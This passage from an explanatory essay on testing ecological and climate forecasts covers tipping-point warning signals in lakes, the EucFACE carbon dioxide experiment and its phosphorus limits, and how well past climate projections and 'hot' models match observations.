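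A sudden intervention gives even less warning. If a flood washes in enough nutrients to take m from 1 to below zero in a day, every earlier reading comes from a stable lake. Large interventions often work like this, because people finish a cull or open a new drain in far less time than it takes to collect a useful series of measurements. In some systems the warning signals are reversed, and Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe models in which recovery speeds up and fluctuations shrink as a transition approaches.

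Infrequent sampling can hide slowing. If the model's time unit is one day, readings taken 30 days apart are almost uncorrelated whether m is 1 or 0.04, because even the slower lake has recovered from a disturbance by then. Algae reproduce within days, and Gsell and colleagues think long sampling intervals may explain the low correlations they found. Fortnightly records did no better than monthly ones, which is what we would expect if both intervals were too long.

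### Detectors trained by machine learning

Machine learning could in principle pick up patterns that a single statistic misses. Real tipping points are too rare to provide much training data, so developers have trained some detectors on simulated ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such neural network, EWSNet, on their lake records without adapting it to each lake. One version recognised 92% of the monthly series that led to a critical transition but correctly classed only 20% of the others as safe. At those rates, the study's 44 series with a transition and 242 without would produce about 40 correct alarms and more than 190 false ones, so an alarm would hardly change the odds that a transition was coming. A version that rescaled the data correctly classed 77% of the safe series but caught only 12% of the transitions.

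*Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that does not need simulated training data. It trains a small network on successive stretches of the record under study, uses the network to estimate how stable the system is in each stretch, and extends the trend to the point where the system would lose stability. The method outperformed those it was compared with on simulated systems and eight real datasets. Li, Zhu and colleagues also apply it to the Atlantic overturning circulation, where no one can yet check the prediction. The basic simulations had 20,000 data points and little noise, while half the lake records that O'Brien and colleagues used were no longer than 17 years, or about 200 monthly readings. Success in those simulations is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on a typical monitored lake.

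### How common are ecological thresholds?

A better detector would have limited use if few ecosystems had thresholds of this kind. Spears (2017) warns that evidence for sudden shifts in lakes often relies on an assumption about the shift's form that researchers have seldom tested against alternatives.

Hillebrand and colleagues (2020) looked for thresholds in 36 meta-analyses, which together contained 4,601 measured effects of pressures such as warming, fertilisation and fishing. In 23 of the 36, the response changed as the pressure increased. But in none of the 36 did the responses split into two groups, as they should have if many ecosystems had crossed a threshold. Only three had a pattern consistent with a new type of response above some level of pressure: mammals under changing land use, corals under warming, and soil or water microbes under fertilisation.

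Lade (2021) and three co-authors replied that pooled data cannot rule out thresholds in single ecosystems. If ten lakes turned turbid at ten different phosphorus levels, from 50 to 140 micrograms per litre, each lake would change abruptly, but their average would change gradually as phosphorus rose. Hillebrand's own simulations support this objection, since modest differences between cases made real thresholds undetectable. The meta-analyses are therefore good evidence that nobody can read a general safety limit from such data, but they do little to show that a particular lake has no threshold.

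The two teams draw different lessons for managers. Lade's team argues that ignoring a possible threshold risks irreversible damage, and cites experiments in which people took less of a resource when they knew it had a threshold. Hillebrand's team worries that belief in thresholds makes small pressures seem safe. In its data, some ecosystem measurements changed more than fivefold even under the weakest pressures.

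Shallow lakes should be the easiest place to test whether ecosystems have two stable states, because ecologists cite them as an example more often than any other ecosystem. Davidson and colleagues examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. If lakes stay clear or turbid for years at the same nutrient level, averaging several years of data should produce two distinct groups, and a single line relating algae to nutrients should fit no better than it does for single years. The researchers confirmed this with simulated lakes. The real lakes formed one group, and the fit improved with averaging. In the 99 lakes with enough data, phosphorus explained 70% of the differences in chlorophyll, a measure of algae, in single years and 83% over five years.

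This is stronger evidence than the pooled experiments provide, but part of the close relationship is automatic. Total phosphorus includes the phosphorus inside algae, so a lake full of algae will tend to have a high reading however much phosphorus flows in. Two lakes with the same inflow but different states could therefore both lie near the line.

Fish removals provide a more direct test because researchers can observe how lakes change after an intervention. Davidson and colleagues report that where managers removed fish without cutting nutrients, the water cleared but gradually became turbid again over five to ten years. A stable clear state should have lasted longer. They also describe lakes where fish and plants took 10 to 15 years to respond to a change in nutrients. After a cleanup, such a delay looks like hysteresis at first. A slow lake will eventually clear at the new nutrient level,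 but a lake in a second stable state will stay turbid until managers cut nutrients further or remove fish.

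## A forest given extra carbon dioxide: predictions written before the experiment

Near Sydney, Australia, researchers have changed some patches of a woodland and left similar ones alone, as others did with the Michigan lakes. Since 2013 they have surrounded mature eucalypts in the treated patches with air that contains extra carbon dioxide. Plants make sugar from carbon dioxide, so more of it can speed up their growth, an effect called carbon dioxide fertilisation. Vegetation models predict that this effect will help forests absorb part of what people emit, which affects projections of global temperature. Modellers ran several such models for this woodland before the experiment began.

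### Six rings of trees

In a free-air carbon dioxide enrichment (FACE) experiment, pipes around a plot release the gas into the open air, with no walls or roof to alter the light, wind or rain. The Australian experiment, EucFACE, has six round plots, each 25 metres across. Three of them, chosen at random, receive 150 parts per million more carbon dioxide than the surrounding air during daylight. The atmosphere will take about 50 years to gain that much if carbon dioxide keeps rising by about 3 parts per million a year. The other three plots have the same equipment but receive no extra gas, so they provide an estimate of what would have happened in the treated plots without it.

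Most earlier forest FACE experiments used young or planted trees in temperate regions. The EucFACE woodland has been unmanaged for over 90 years, and its soil contains little available phosphorus, which plants need to build new tissue. *Microbial competition for phosphorus limits the CO2 response of a mature forest* (Jiang, Crous and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that phosphorus shortage affects a third to a half of all land vegetation, including many tropical forests.

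The researchers measured photosynthesis, tree growth, fallen leaves, roots, the gas leaving the soil, and the phosphorus in plants, microbes and soil. The experiment had only three plots per treatment, so natural differences between plots can hide a modest effect.

### Seven forecasts for one woodland

Medlyn, De Kauwe and colleagues (2016), in *Using models to guide field experiments*, used seven vegetation models to predict the change in net primary production:

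net primary production = carbon taken in by photosynthesis − carbon released by the plants' own respiration

The models' predictions for the effect of the extra carbon dioxide ranged from 0.5% to 25%. Their predictions for how much production would fall in a year of low rainfall also varied, from 24% to 70%.

These differences came from a few assumptions about how far a nutrient shortage restricts growth and whether growth itself changes the supply of nutrients from the soil. The models also made different assumptions about how much carbon the trees use through respiration and how strongly dry soil slows them down.

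Unlike the Yellowstone modellers, the forecasters did not know the outcome when they ran their models. In *Competing ecosystem model hypotheses for the CO2 response*, De Kauwe, Medlyn and colleagues (2015) say they made their predictions before the experiment started, whereas earlier comparisons of models with forest FACE experiments were made after the experiments had ended. The forecasts appeared in a journal in 2016, three years after the forest began receiving extra carbon dioxide, and some of the forecasters also worked on the experiment. However, the archive of code and weather data for *Using models to guide field experiments* dates from March 2016, a year before the team published its main results on tree growth.

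The seven predictions ranged from 0.5% to 25%, so at least one was likely to be near the outcome, and a single accurate prediction is weak evidence for the model that made it. Medlyn and colleagues used the disagreement to identify the measurements that would best separate good assumptions from bad ones.

Scientists later described the same forecasts in conflicting ways. Fleischer, Rammig and colleagues write in *Amazon forest response to CO2 fertilization dependent on plant phosphorus acquisition* that the two models that included phosphorus predicted a shortage of it would limit the growth response, as it apparently did. Jiang, Crous and colleagues write that the same two models predicted soil phosphorus processes would not materially affect the response, and that the results contradict this prediction. The accounts may refer to different parts of the models, but the conflict between them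 shows why forecasters should state beforehand which results would count against their forecasts.

### More photosynthesis, little extra wood

*Elevated CO2 does not increase eucalypt forest productivity on a low-phosphorus soil* (2017) reports that after three years, leaves in the enriched plots were photosynthesising 19% faster, but neither tree growth nor any other measure of above-ground production had increased significantly. Trees in ordinary air grew 35% more when researchers gave them phosphorus, so a lack of phosphorus was limiting growth.

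The 19% increase applies to leaves in bright light. For the whole canopy, the increase was only about 11%, or 6% without a correction for differences in leaf area between the plots. Both canopy figures come from Jiang, Medlyn and colleagues (2024), in *Carbon-phosphorus cycle models overestimate CO2 enrichment response in a mature Eucalyptus forest*. A detailed canopy model produced them, because nobody measured the photosynthesis of the whole canopy directly.

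Most of the surplus carbon seems to have gone underground. The trees added no detectable extra biomass over the first four years and their respiration did not increase, but the soil released more carbon dioxide. Most likely, the roots passed more sugar to microbes and fungi, which soon respired it. The researchers inferred this flow from the rest of the carbon budget. Three independent estimates of the ecosystem's yearly carbon gain showed no significant effect of the extra carbon dioxide.

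### How microbes may keep phosphorus from the trees

Jiang, Crous and colleagues added up the phosphorus in the woodland over six years. In the plots with ordinary air, they found:

| Phosphorus | Grams per square metre |
|---|---|
| In the top 60 cm of soil | 31.8 |
| Part of that held in microbes | 5.97 |
| Part of that readily available to plants | 1.15 |
| In all the plants | 1.60 |
| Needed by the plants each year | 0.71 |
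| Recycled each year from their own old tissue | 0.32 |
| Taken from the soil each year | 0.39 |

In the proposed mechanism, the leaves make extra sugar, and the trees send some of it to their roots, which release it into the soil. The sugar lets microbes break down more dead matter, which frees phosphorus. But the microbes are short of phosphorus too, and they take it up before the roots can. The trees therefore gain little phosphorus and cannot build much more wood.

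Plant growth depends on two quantities:

growth = phosphorus taken up × growth per gram of phosphorus

Under extra carbon dioxide, estimated phosphorus uptake was 8% higher and growth per gram of phosphorus was 2% higher, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. Leaves captured about 10% more carbon per gram of phosphorus, but growth did not increase to match.

Even a useful change in phosphorus supply would be hard to detect. To grow 10% more, the plants together would need another 0.039 grams of phosphorus per square metre of soil each year, assuming their chemistry and the share of phosphorus recycled stayed the same. That is less than 1% of the phosphorus in the microbes. The uncertainty in how extra carbon dioxide affected the microbes' yearly gain or loss of phosphorus was 0.71 grams, about 18 times the plants' extra need.

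The uptake figures alone cannot establish that a lack of phosphorus limited growth, because the researchers calculated uptake from plant growth and the phosphorus content of plant tissue. Low growth from any cause would therefore lower the estimate. The fertilised trees are better evidence of that limit. Soil measurements also showed little or no sign that extra carbon dioxide had made more phosphorus available.

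The microbes' role is less certain. Jiang, Crous and colleagues infer it mainly from the large amount of phosphorus that microbes hold. But the soil released 0.67 grams of phosphorus a year beyond what the microbes took up, more than the 0.39 grams that the plants used. The researchers respond that 92% of the fine roots are in the top 30 centimetres, so the trees probably miss much of the phosphorus released further down.

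### Testing models that include phosphorus

If the early models failed because most of them left out phosphorus, models that include it should do better. Jiang, Medlyn and colleagues compared eight such models with the data. Six were separate models, and the other two were versions of these with more detailed soil microbes. The comparison was not an advance forecast, because the modellers received measurements from the ordinary-air plots to help them calibrate, and one model, GDAY, already had a feature its developers had added to match findings from EucFACE.

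On average, the models predicted that extra carbon dioxide would make the forest store another 129 grams of carbon per square metre each year, or about 1.3 tonnes per hectare. Individual predictions ranged from −4 to 245 grams. The observations showed no significant effect, but they were too imprecise to rule out most of the models.

The parts of the carbon budget were more revealing. The models predicted an average increase of 20% in the canopy's photosynthesis, about two to three times the estimates from the site. They also disagreed about where the surplus carbon went:

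| | Main destination of the extra carbon |
|---|---|
| CABLE-POP and both versions of ORCHIDEE | Respiration by the plants |
| LPJ-GUESS | New plant tissue |
| ELM and both versions of QUINCY | Mostly a reserve inside the plants |
| GDAY | The soil, through the roots |
| The woodland itself | Probably the soil, through roots and fungi |

No model, not even GDAY, reproduced the observed rise in soil respiration. Only the version of QUINCY with detailed microbes matched the responses of both photosynthesis and leaf area, but its simulated plants then stored much of the extra carbon. Three other models correctly predicted how much more phosphorus the plants would need, but in those models the plants needed it because they grew more tissue, whereas in the woodland they needed it mainly because their fine roots contained more phosphorus.

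### How a correct total can hide wrong parts

A carbon budget makes it easy for errors to cancel:

carbon stored = photosynthesis − plant respiration − soil respiration

Suppose that extra carbon dioxide changes a forest and a model of it as follows, in grams of carbon per square metre per year. The numbers are invented.

| Change in | Forest | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Photosynthesis | +100 | +200 |
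| Plant respiration | 0 | +200 |
| Soil respiration | +100 | 0 |
| Carbon stored | 0 | 0 |

The model gets the stored carbon exactly right but everything else wrong. If a modeller corrects photosynthesis but not plant respiration, the model becomes more realistic, but its prediction of stored carbon becomes less accurate because it now predicts a loss of 100 grams.

The hidden errors also affect the next forecast. Sugar that reaches the forest soil might eventually free some phosphorus and let the trees grow. This cannot happen in the model, however long the experiment runs, because the same carbon has already gone back to the air.

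Errors of this kind occurred in tests of 11 models against two earlier experiments in the United States. *Comprehensive ecosystem model-data synthesis* (Walker et al., 2014) reports that accuracy sometimes depended on biases that offset each other. *Where does the carbon go?*, a companion study of the same experiments, examines the assumptions behind each prediction. It does not score the models on how well they fitted the observations, because a model can easily produce good numbers for the wrong reasons.

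### Why adding phosphorus did not narrow the forecasts

Jiang, Medlyn and colleagues ran GDAY and LPJ-GUESS with and without phosphorus. As expected, both models predicted less carbon in plants and smaller responses to carbon dioxide when phosphorus was included. Yet the average and spread of the eight models' predictions did not differ greatly from those of the advance forecasts, most of which came from models without phosphorus. The two sets of predictions also used different models and site data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of phosphorus.

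Part of the explanation is that phosphorus did not cause the largest error in predicted photosynthesis. Extra carbon dioxide helps a lot in strong light, where photosynthesis is limited by Rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide, and less in shade, where it is limited by light. In most of the models, the Rubisco limit seems to have dominated the response of the whole canopy, although much of the real canopy was limited by light.

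Adding phosphorus to the models also added assumptions that few measurements can check. Some models let plants build tissue with less phosphorus, which allows more growth at first. The dead leaves then contain less phosphorus too, so microbes keep a larger share of it. Other models let plants draw phosphorus from soil minerals without using any carbon, which Jiang, Crous and colleagues consider unrealistic.

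Adding more detail about microbes did not improve the predictions either. The two model versions with this detail predicted that extra carbon dioxide would reduce the release of phosphorus from the soil, whereas their simpler counterparts predicted an increase. The woodland data also suggest an increase, though the uncertainty is large.

Forecasts for a planned experiment in the Amazon rainforest show the same pattern. Fleischer and colleagues ran 14 models with 200 parts per million of extra carbon dioxide for 15 years:

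| Nutrients in the models | Extra carbon in plants, grams per square metre a year |
|---|---|
| None (3 models) | 163 ± 65 |
| Nitrogen (5 models) | 145 ± 83 |
| Nitrogen and phosphorus (6 models) | 79 ± 63 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across the models in each group. Including phosphorus halved the average but left the spread almost unchanged, so the spread rose from 40% of the average in the first group to 80% in the last. Predictions from the six models with phosphorus ranged from 5 to 140 grams. Modellers had added a process that matters, but they did not know how strong it was or how plants adapt to it.

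### Forests that responded differently

The two American experiments show that early agreement can mislead even when it lasts a long time. One was in a pine plantation at Duke Forest in North Carolina, where three plots received an extra 200 parts per million of carbon dioxide from 1996. The other was in a plantation of sweetgum, a broadleaved tree, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where two plots received extra carbon dioxide from 1998. The two plantations had similar climates and similar growth at the start.

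Extra carbon dioxide raised productivity by about 23% over the first years of experiments in planted temperate forests, as *Elevated CO2 does not increase eucalypt forest productivity on a low-phosphorus soil* notes. The early responses were so similar that modellers began to use them as a benchmark. At the Duke site the extra growth lasted for the ten years studied, but at the Oak Ridge site it later declined strongly.

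In *Evaluation of 11 terrestrial carbon–nitrogen cycle models against observations* (2014), Zaehle, Medlyn and colleagues tested whether models that include nitrogen could explain why the two forests responded differently. They expected the models to succeed because one forest was evergreen and the other lost its leaves each year. Most models reproduced the initial increase at both sites, but none reproduced both the lasting response at Duke and the decline at Oak Ridge.

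The models tended to predict a growing shortage of nitrogen, because extra growth locks nitrogen into wood and dead matter and leaves less for new growth. This is plausible, but the trees took up more nitrogen than the models allowed. A model that matched the first few years could therefore still be wrong about the tenth. Zaehle and colleagues conclude that two experiments are too few to settle how forests respond, although they think the models captured enough important features to lend some support to the models' projections.

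It is also unclear how far the Australian result applies elsewhere. In the Amazon, researchers enclosed small understorey trees in open-topped chambers on phosphorus-poor soil and gave some of them extra carbon dioxide. *Amazonian understory forests change phosphorus acquisition strategies under elevated CO2* reports that those trees did grow more above ground. The chambers were only 2.4 metres wide and held no full-grown trees, so the experiment does not show how the whole forest would respond. César Terrer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted by Wood Central, calls the wider relevance of EucFACE an open question. Terrer adds that drought, heat and fire are changing the carbon in forests more than the direct response to carbon dioxide is.

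### Adding the missing phosphorus

In 2023, the EucFACE team fertilised the whole experiment with phosphorus to test whether a phosphorus shortage had prevented the extra growth. *Ecological forecasting to support experimental design* (Medlyn, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight models were again used to predict the outcome in advance. The forecasting instructions, which Jiang et al. published with their 2024 comparison, specify doses of 0, 1.5 or 3 grams of phosphorus per square metre a year for three years. Even the 1.5-gram dose is almost four times what the plants take from the soil in a year.

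The test is whether phosphorus fertiliser increases tree growth more in air enriched with carbon dioxide than in ordinary air. Suppose that growth without fertiliser is 100 in both. If a shortage of phosphorus is all that prevents the trees from responding to carbon dioxide, fertiliser might raise growth to 135 in ordinary air and 155 in enriched air. If something else also prevents a response, growth might be 135 in both. Either result would show that the trees need phosphorus, but only the first would show that the shortage had prevented a response to carbon dioxide.

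The models' predictions are closer to the second result. *Phosphorus enrichment does not enlarge the predicted CO2 fertilization effect* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that added phosphorus would not increase the effect of carbon dioxide on the carbon the forest stores. If the enriched trees now grow much more wood than the others, the models will have missed an important interaction. If they do not, the forecast will have been right, but the models may still be wrong about the reason, as the earlier test showed.

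The team fertilised all the plots with phosphorus, so comparing them shows the effect of carbon dioxide when phosphorus is plentiful, but not the effect of the phosphorus itself. To measure that, the researchers have to compare the woodland with unfertilised trees nearby or with its own past, when the weather was different.

In the first results from the fertilised woodland, trees given extra carbon dioxide still sent much of their carbon into the soil, but used it to grow more fine roots instead of releasing it, according to Western Sydney University's *New study reveals how phosphorus changes the way eucalypt forests respond*. This supports the idea that the trees had been releasing carbon to obtain phosphorus. The result is weaker evidence of lasting carbon storage, because fine roots at the site live only about a year and a half.

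Any boost may also fade. In *Phosphorus limitation constrains microbial carbon–nitrogen cycling in a Eucalyptus forest*, Rumeau, Sgouridis and colleagues (2026) found that relieving the phosphorus shortage can quickly stimulate soil microbes, but warn that the growing microbes may then make nitrogen scarce. *Loss of P fertilizer effectiveness in raising soil P availability* (2025) reports that in a pasture given extra carbon dioxide and phosphorus fertiliser for about 24 years, the added carbon dioxide lowered the phosphorus available in the topsoil by 27%. The EucFACE forecasts run to 2069, and wood accumulates slowly, so the first few years of root and soil data cannot show whether the models are right about carbon storage.

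## Fifty years of global warming projections: what was predicted well and what was not

Carbon dioxide also affects forests indirectly, by warming the planet. People have added greenhouse gases to the air since the 19th century, an unplanned press perturbation. There is no second Earth without emissions to serve as a control, but the global average temperature would have changed little without human influence. A projection of warming is therefore also a forecast of the intervention's effect.

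The planet was on average about 1.26 °C warmer in 2016–2025 than in 1850–1900, and human activity caused nearly all of that warming. The surface has warmed by 0.23 °C per decade since 1984, according to RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, a page that climate scientists update every year. Modellers have published temperature projections since 1970, so there are now decades of measurements to check them against.

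### Two ways to score a projection

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, collected 14 projections from papers published between 1970 and 1993, and three from the first three IPCC reports. They compared each projection with measurements from the year it was published to 2017, or to the projection's final year if that came first. They left a 2007 IPCC projection out of the main analysis because ten years of data were too few to judge it.

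The first method compares the projected rate of warming with the measured rate. A projection counts as consistent if the 95% uncertainty range for the difference between the two rates includes zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

A projection can fail this test because the modellers expected the wrong emissions, even if their physics was right. The second method therefore divides the warming by the radiative forcing that caused it:

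implied TCR = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

Transient climate response (TCR) is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled, after about 70 years, in a simulation where it rises by 1% a year. The 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide in watts per square metre, so the result is in degrees. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

A projection with a wide uncertainty range can easily count as "consistent". The team also calculated a skill score, which is 1 for a perfect projection and below 0 for one that is less accurate than a prediction of no change. The average score was 0.69 by both methods. No change was a plausible prediction in the 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. One member of the team, Gavin Schmidt, works at the NASA institute that produced several of the projections, but the team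 published its data and code for others to check.

### Separating wrong emissions from wrong physics

In 1988, James Hansen and colleagues at that institute ran a climate model with three scenarios for future emissions. They called Scenario B perhaps the most plausible, and the projections featured prominently in testimony to the US Congress. The forcing and skill figures below come from Hausfather and colleagues and run to 2017, while the warming rates come from RealClimate and include more recent years.

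| | Growth in forcing, compared with the real growth | Warming per decade since 1984 | Skill on temperature | Skill on temperature relative to forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 97% faster | 0.35 °C | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Scenario B | 27% faster | 0.29 °C | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Scenario C | Almost none after 2000 | 0.15 °C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Observed | | 0.23 °C | | |

Between 1988 and 2017, Scenario B overestimated the warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% too fast, mainly because Hansen's team expected more methane and halocarbons (industrial gases, some once common in refrigerators). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing. The emissions assumption therefore explains slightly more than half of the error.

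Part of the remaining 21% error arises because the model's figure is for air temperature everywhere, while the observations use water temperature over the oceans, where the water warms more slowly than the air. This lowers the measured trend by about 7% compared with the model's. Allowing for it leaves an error of about 13%, well within the uncertainty of the forcing and temperature estimates.

Scenario C shows a limit of the second method. Its forcing hardly changed after 2000, but the model's ocean was still responding to earlier forcing, so temperatures kept rising. Dividing this warming by almost no new forcing makes the model look too sensitive, even though the same model scores well in the other two scenarios.

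Several projections from the 1970s were accurate partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. They assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to a forcing at once, which exaggerates warming because the oceans take decades to heat up. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. Mitchell's 1970 projection scores 0.91 on temperature but only 0.41 once the forcing is taken into account. Sawyer's 1972 projection scores 0.83 on both measures, though RealClimate (2019) calls its accuracy "somewhat fortuitous".

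### Why the global average is easier to predict than its parts

Simple models could do this well because the Earth gains and loses almost all its heat through radiation. Suppose outside influences add a forcing F and the planet warms by T. A warmer planet radiates more heat to space, an extra λ watts per square metre for each degree. While the forcing grows steadily, the deep ocean also absorbs roughly κ watts for each degree. The budget balances when:

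F = λT + κT, so T = F / (λ + κ)

If λ + κ is 2 and the forcing is 2.5, the planet warms by 1.25 °C. A model with roughly the right value of λ + κ will project average warming well, even if it represents winds and rain poorly.

Winds and currents move heat around the planet but cannot remove it, so regional errors in modelling them can cancel in the global average. For example, if the eastern and western halves of the planet each have a forcing of 2 and a λ of 1, both warm by 2 °C, ignoring the ocean's heat uptake. If the winds carry an extra 0.5 watts per square metre from east to west, the east warms by 1.5 °C and the west by 2.5 °C. A model without this change in the winds is wrong by half a degree in each half, but its global average is exactly right.

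The errors cancel completely only if both halves lose heat to space equally easily. Suppose λ is 2 in the west. Without the extra transport, the halves warm by 2 °C and 1 °C, an average of 1.5 °C. With it, they warm by 1.5 °C and 1.25 °C, an average of about 1.4 °C. The pattern of warming can therefore affect the global average, though in this example the extra transport changes the average much less than it changes the warming in the east.

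### Which regional changes the models got right

In *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well climate models reproduce 27 kinds of observed change. They classed ten as successes, seven as partial successes, six as discrepancies and four as uncertain:

| Result | Examples |
|---|---|
| Success: direction and size about right | Global average temperature, total moisture in the air, marine heatwaves, heavier extreme rainfall worldwide, a weaker summer jet stream in the northern hemisphere |
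| Partial success: direction right, size wrong or doubtful | Warming high above the tropics (too strong in most models), the growing contrast between wet and dry parts of the tropics (too weak), the loss of Arctic sea ice |
| Discrepancy | The tropical Pacific temperature pattern, the winter North Atlantic jet, summer heat in western and central Europe, humidity near the ground in dry regions |
| Uncertain | Winter temperatures in central Eurasia, the strength of winter storms in the southern hemisphere |

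Most of these comparisons use simulations that modellers ran afterwards with the observed forcing, so they test how the models respond to forcing, not what anyone predicted beforehand. But models from the 1970s and 1980s did predict some patterns in advance, including that the Arctic would warm faster than the rest of the planet and that land would warm faster than sea.

Models also correctly predicted that ozone loss would shift the southern hemisphere's westerly winds towards the pole, and that the shift would stall as ozone began to recover.

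Some apparent failures of the models came from faulty comparisons. Earlier research found that severe winter cold was becoming more common in the north, contrary to the models. But this result came from changes in the coverage of the temperature data, and the corrected data show cold extremes declining, as the models do. Apparent successes can also be misleading. For example, in an earlier generation of models, only the simulations with too much global warming lost as much Arctic sea ice as was observed.

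The counts don't measure a success rate. Simpson and colleagues note that discrepancies may be easier to publish than successes, and that testing enough regions and variables will produce some mismatches by chance.

### The tropical Pacific

Trade winds along the equator push warm surface water in the Pacific towards Indonesia, and colder water rises off South America. Most models predict that greenhouse gases will warm the eastern Pacific faster than the western Pacific, reducing the temperature difference between them. Instead, part of the east has cooled relative to the west in recent decades, increasing the difference.

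Simpson and colleagues compared the change from 1979 to 2023 in 495 simulations. Only one simulation reached the average of a leading set of observational estimates, and only 20 (4%) reached the lowest estimate in that set.

Each simulation includes its own natural fluctuations, so chance alone could explain the mismatch only if the real fluctuations were extreme. A fault shared by the models seems more likely, and they may misrepresent the normal climate of the tropical Pacific. The Southern Ocean may also be involved. Its surface has cooled slightly where models projected warming, and when modellers artificially cool it in simulations, the Pacific further north also cools.

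Models that match the observed global average may do so by combining too much warming in the eastern Pacific with too little elsewhere. Simulations that warm the eastern Pacific more tend to warm the whole planet more. Given how little the eastern Pacific has actually warmed, this relationship implies less global warming than has occurred.

### The winter jet over the North Atlantic

The North Atlantic jet is a belt of strong westerly wind that steers winter storms towards Europe. It has strengthened since 1951, and this has affected European rainfall. Simpson and colleagues report that models reproduce neither the strengthening nor its effects on rain.

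The jet stream depends on the temperature difference between the tropics and the Arctic. Warming increases that difference at high altitude, where the tropics warm more, and reduces it near the ground, where the Arctic warms more. The first effect tends to strengthen the jet and the second tends to weaken it. If the first effect is +1.0 and the second is −0.8, in arbitrary units, the net change is +0.2. A model that overestimates only the second effect by 50% would predict a change of −0.2 and get the direction wrong. Prey 1 in the earlier food web was hard to predict for the same reason.

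The models' response to greenhouse gases could still be right. The North Atlantic also fluctuates naturally over decades, and if the models underestimate those fluctuations, the observed trend could fall outside the simulated range. The forcing data that modellers supply could also be wrong, as may have happened with the weakening of summer storms in the northern hemisphere. One generation of models missed that change and the next captured it, possibly because modellers had corrected the figures for aerosols, the small particles in polluted air. The cause matters to European flood planners because a natural fluctuation may reverse, whereas a response to greenhouse gases will probably continue.

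### How calibration weakens the test

A match with past warming is weaker evidence if modellers adjusted the model to produce it. Most climate models are tuned, directly or indirectly, to the temperature record, as Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*. The projections that Hausfather's team scored largely avoid this problem because they were published before the measurements were made.

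Aerosols make calibration especially risky. They reflect sunlight and so hide part of the warming from greenhouse gases, but nobody knows exactly how much. Two invented models show the consequence, with forcings in watts per square metre:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas forcing | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Aerosol forcing | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Warming per unit of forcing | 0.48 °C | 0.60 °C |
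| Warming so far | 1.2 °C | 1.2 °C |
| Eventual warming if the aerosols disappeared | 1.7 °C | 2.1 °C |

Like the two growth rates for the undisturbed deer herd, both match the past perfectly but predict different effects from an intervention, in this case cleaning up the air.

### The dispute over "hot" models

The generation of models behind the IPCC's 2021 report gives values for the transient climate response from 1.3 to 3.0 °C. The IPCC judged that the real value very likely lies between 1.2 and 2.4 °C, with a best estimate of 1.8 °C. Scientists call the models above this range "hot", and many leave them out. RealClimate, for example, also plots only the models between 1.4 and 2.2 °C.

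One reason for excluding the hot models comes from a method called an emergent constraint. Researchers plot each model's past warming against its transient response, draw a line through the points, and read off the response that corresponds to the observed warming. Hot models usually simulate too much warming in recent decades, so this method tends to rule them out.

Gyuleva and colleagues argue that earlier studies set the limit too low. Natural fluctuations, including cool conditions in the eastern Pacific, slowed warming between 1981 and 2014, the period one influential study used. The team trained a statistical model to estimate the size of these fluctuations from maps of surface temperature. Subtracting them raised the estimated response for those years by about 0.2 °C.

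Their second line of evidence is the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs from the sun and the energy it radiates to space. It averaged 1.12 watts per square metre in 2013–25, up from 0.79 in 2006–18, according to Carbon Brief's *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming*. Models tend to show similar trends in the total, perhaps because modellers tune it, but different trends in its parts. In hot models, the planet absorbs much more sunlight as clouds and ice shrink, and radiates much more heat because it is warmer. Satellite data since 2001 fit this pattern better than the pattern in cooler models.

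| Evidence | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1981–2024, before removing fluctuations (Gyuleva and colleagues) | 1.7 °C | 1.2–2.2 °C |
| Energy imbalance 2001–2024, before removing fluctuations (Gyuleva and colleagues) | 2.4 °C | 1.8–3.0 °C |
| Gyuleva and colleagues' proposed range | 2.25 °C | 1.9–2.6 °C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 1.8 °C | 1.2–2.4 °C |

The study received wide coverage in August 2026, and other scientists responded favourably but cautiously. In *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, Aris (2026) quotes Trude Storelvmo of the University of Oslo, who calls the approach sound. Drew Shindell of Duke University welcomes the removal of natural fluctuations but is not convinced that the radiation trends are a good way to judge models. Gyuleva says the results need confirmation from other evidence.

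Two months earlier, Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) had published a different conclusion in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*. Using temperature alone, they compared 1975–85 with 2014–24 in 31 models and estimated a response of 1.81 °C, with a range of 1.28 to 2.33 °C. They concluded that the record warmth of 2023 and 2024 does not justify a higher range. Steven Sherwood of the University of New South Wales told Aris that the recent warming would raise estimates whichever method researchers used, though it raised Boardman's only slightly.

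The long temperature record is less sensitive to a few unusual years, but modellers are also most likely to have used it to tune their models. The satellite record is shorter but offers a more independent test. Gyuleva and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from short, recent trends are much more uncertain, and that natural fluctuations could explain why recent temperatures imply a stronger response than the longer record does. They also trained their statistical model on climate models, most of which get the tropical Pacific wrong.

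The proposed range of 1.9 to 2.6 °C is also probably too narrow. Gyuleva and colleagues derived it from the overlap between the temperature and energy estimates, which shrinks as the estimates diverge, so the method gives a narrower range when the evidence conflicts more. If they had used the upper limit from the longer temperature record, 2.3 °C, the range would have been 0.4 °C wide, even though no model in the study matched both of the long-standing trends.

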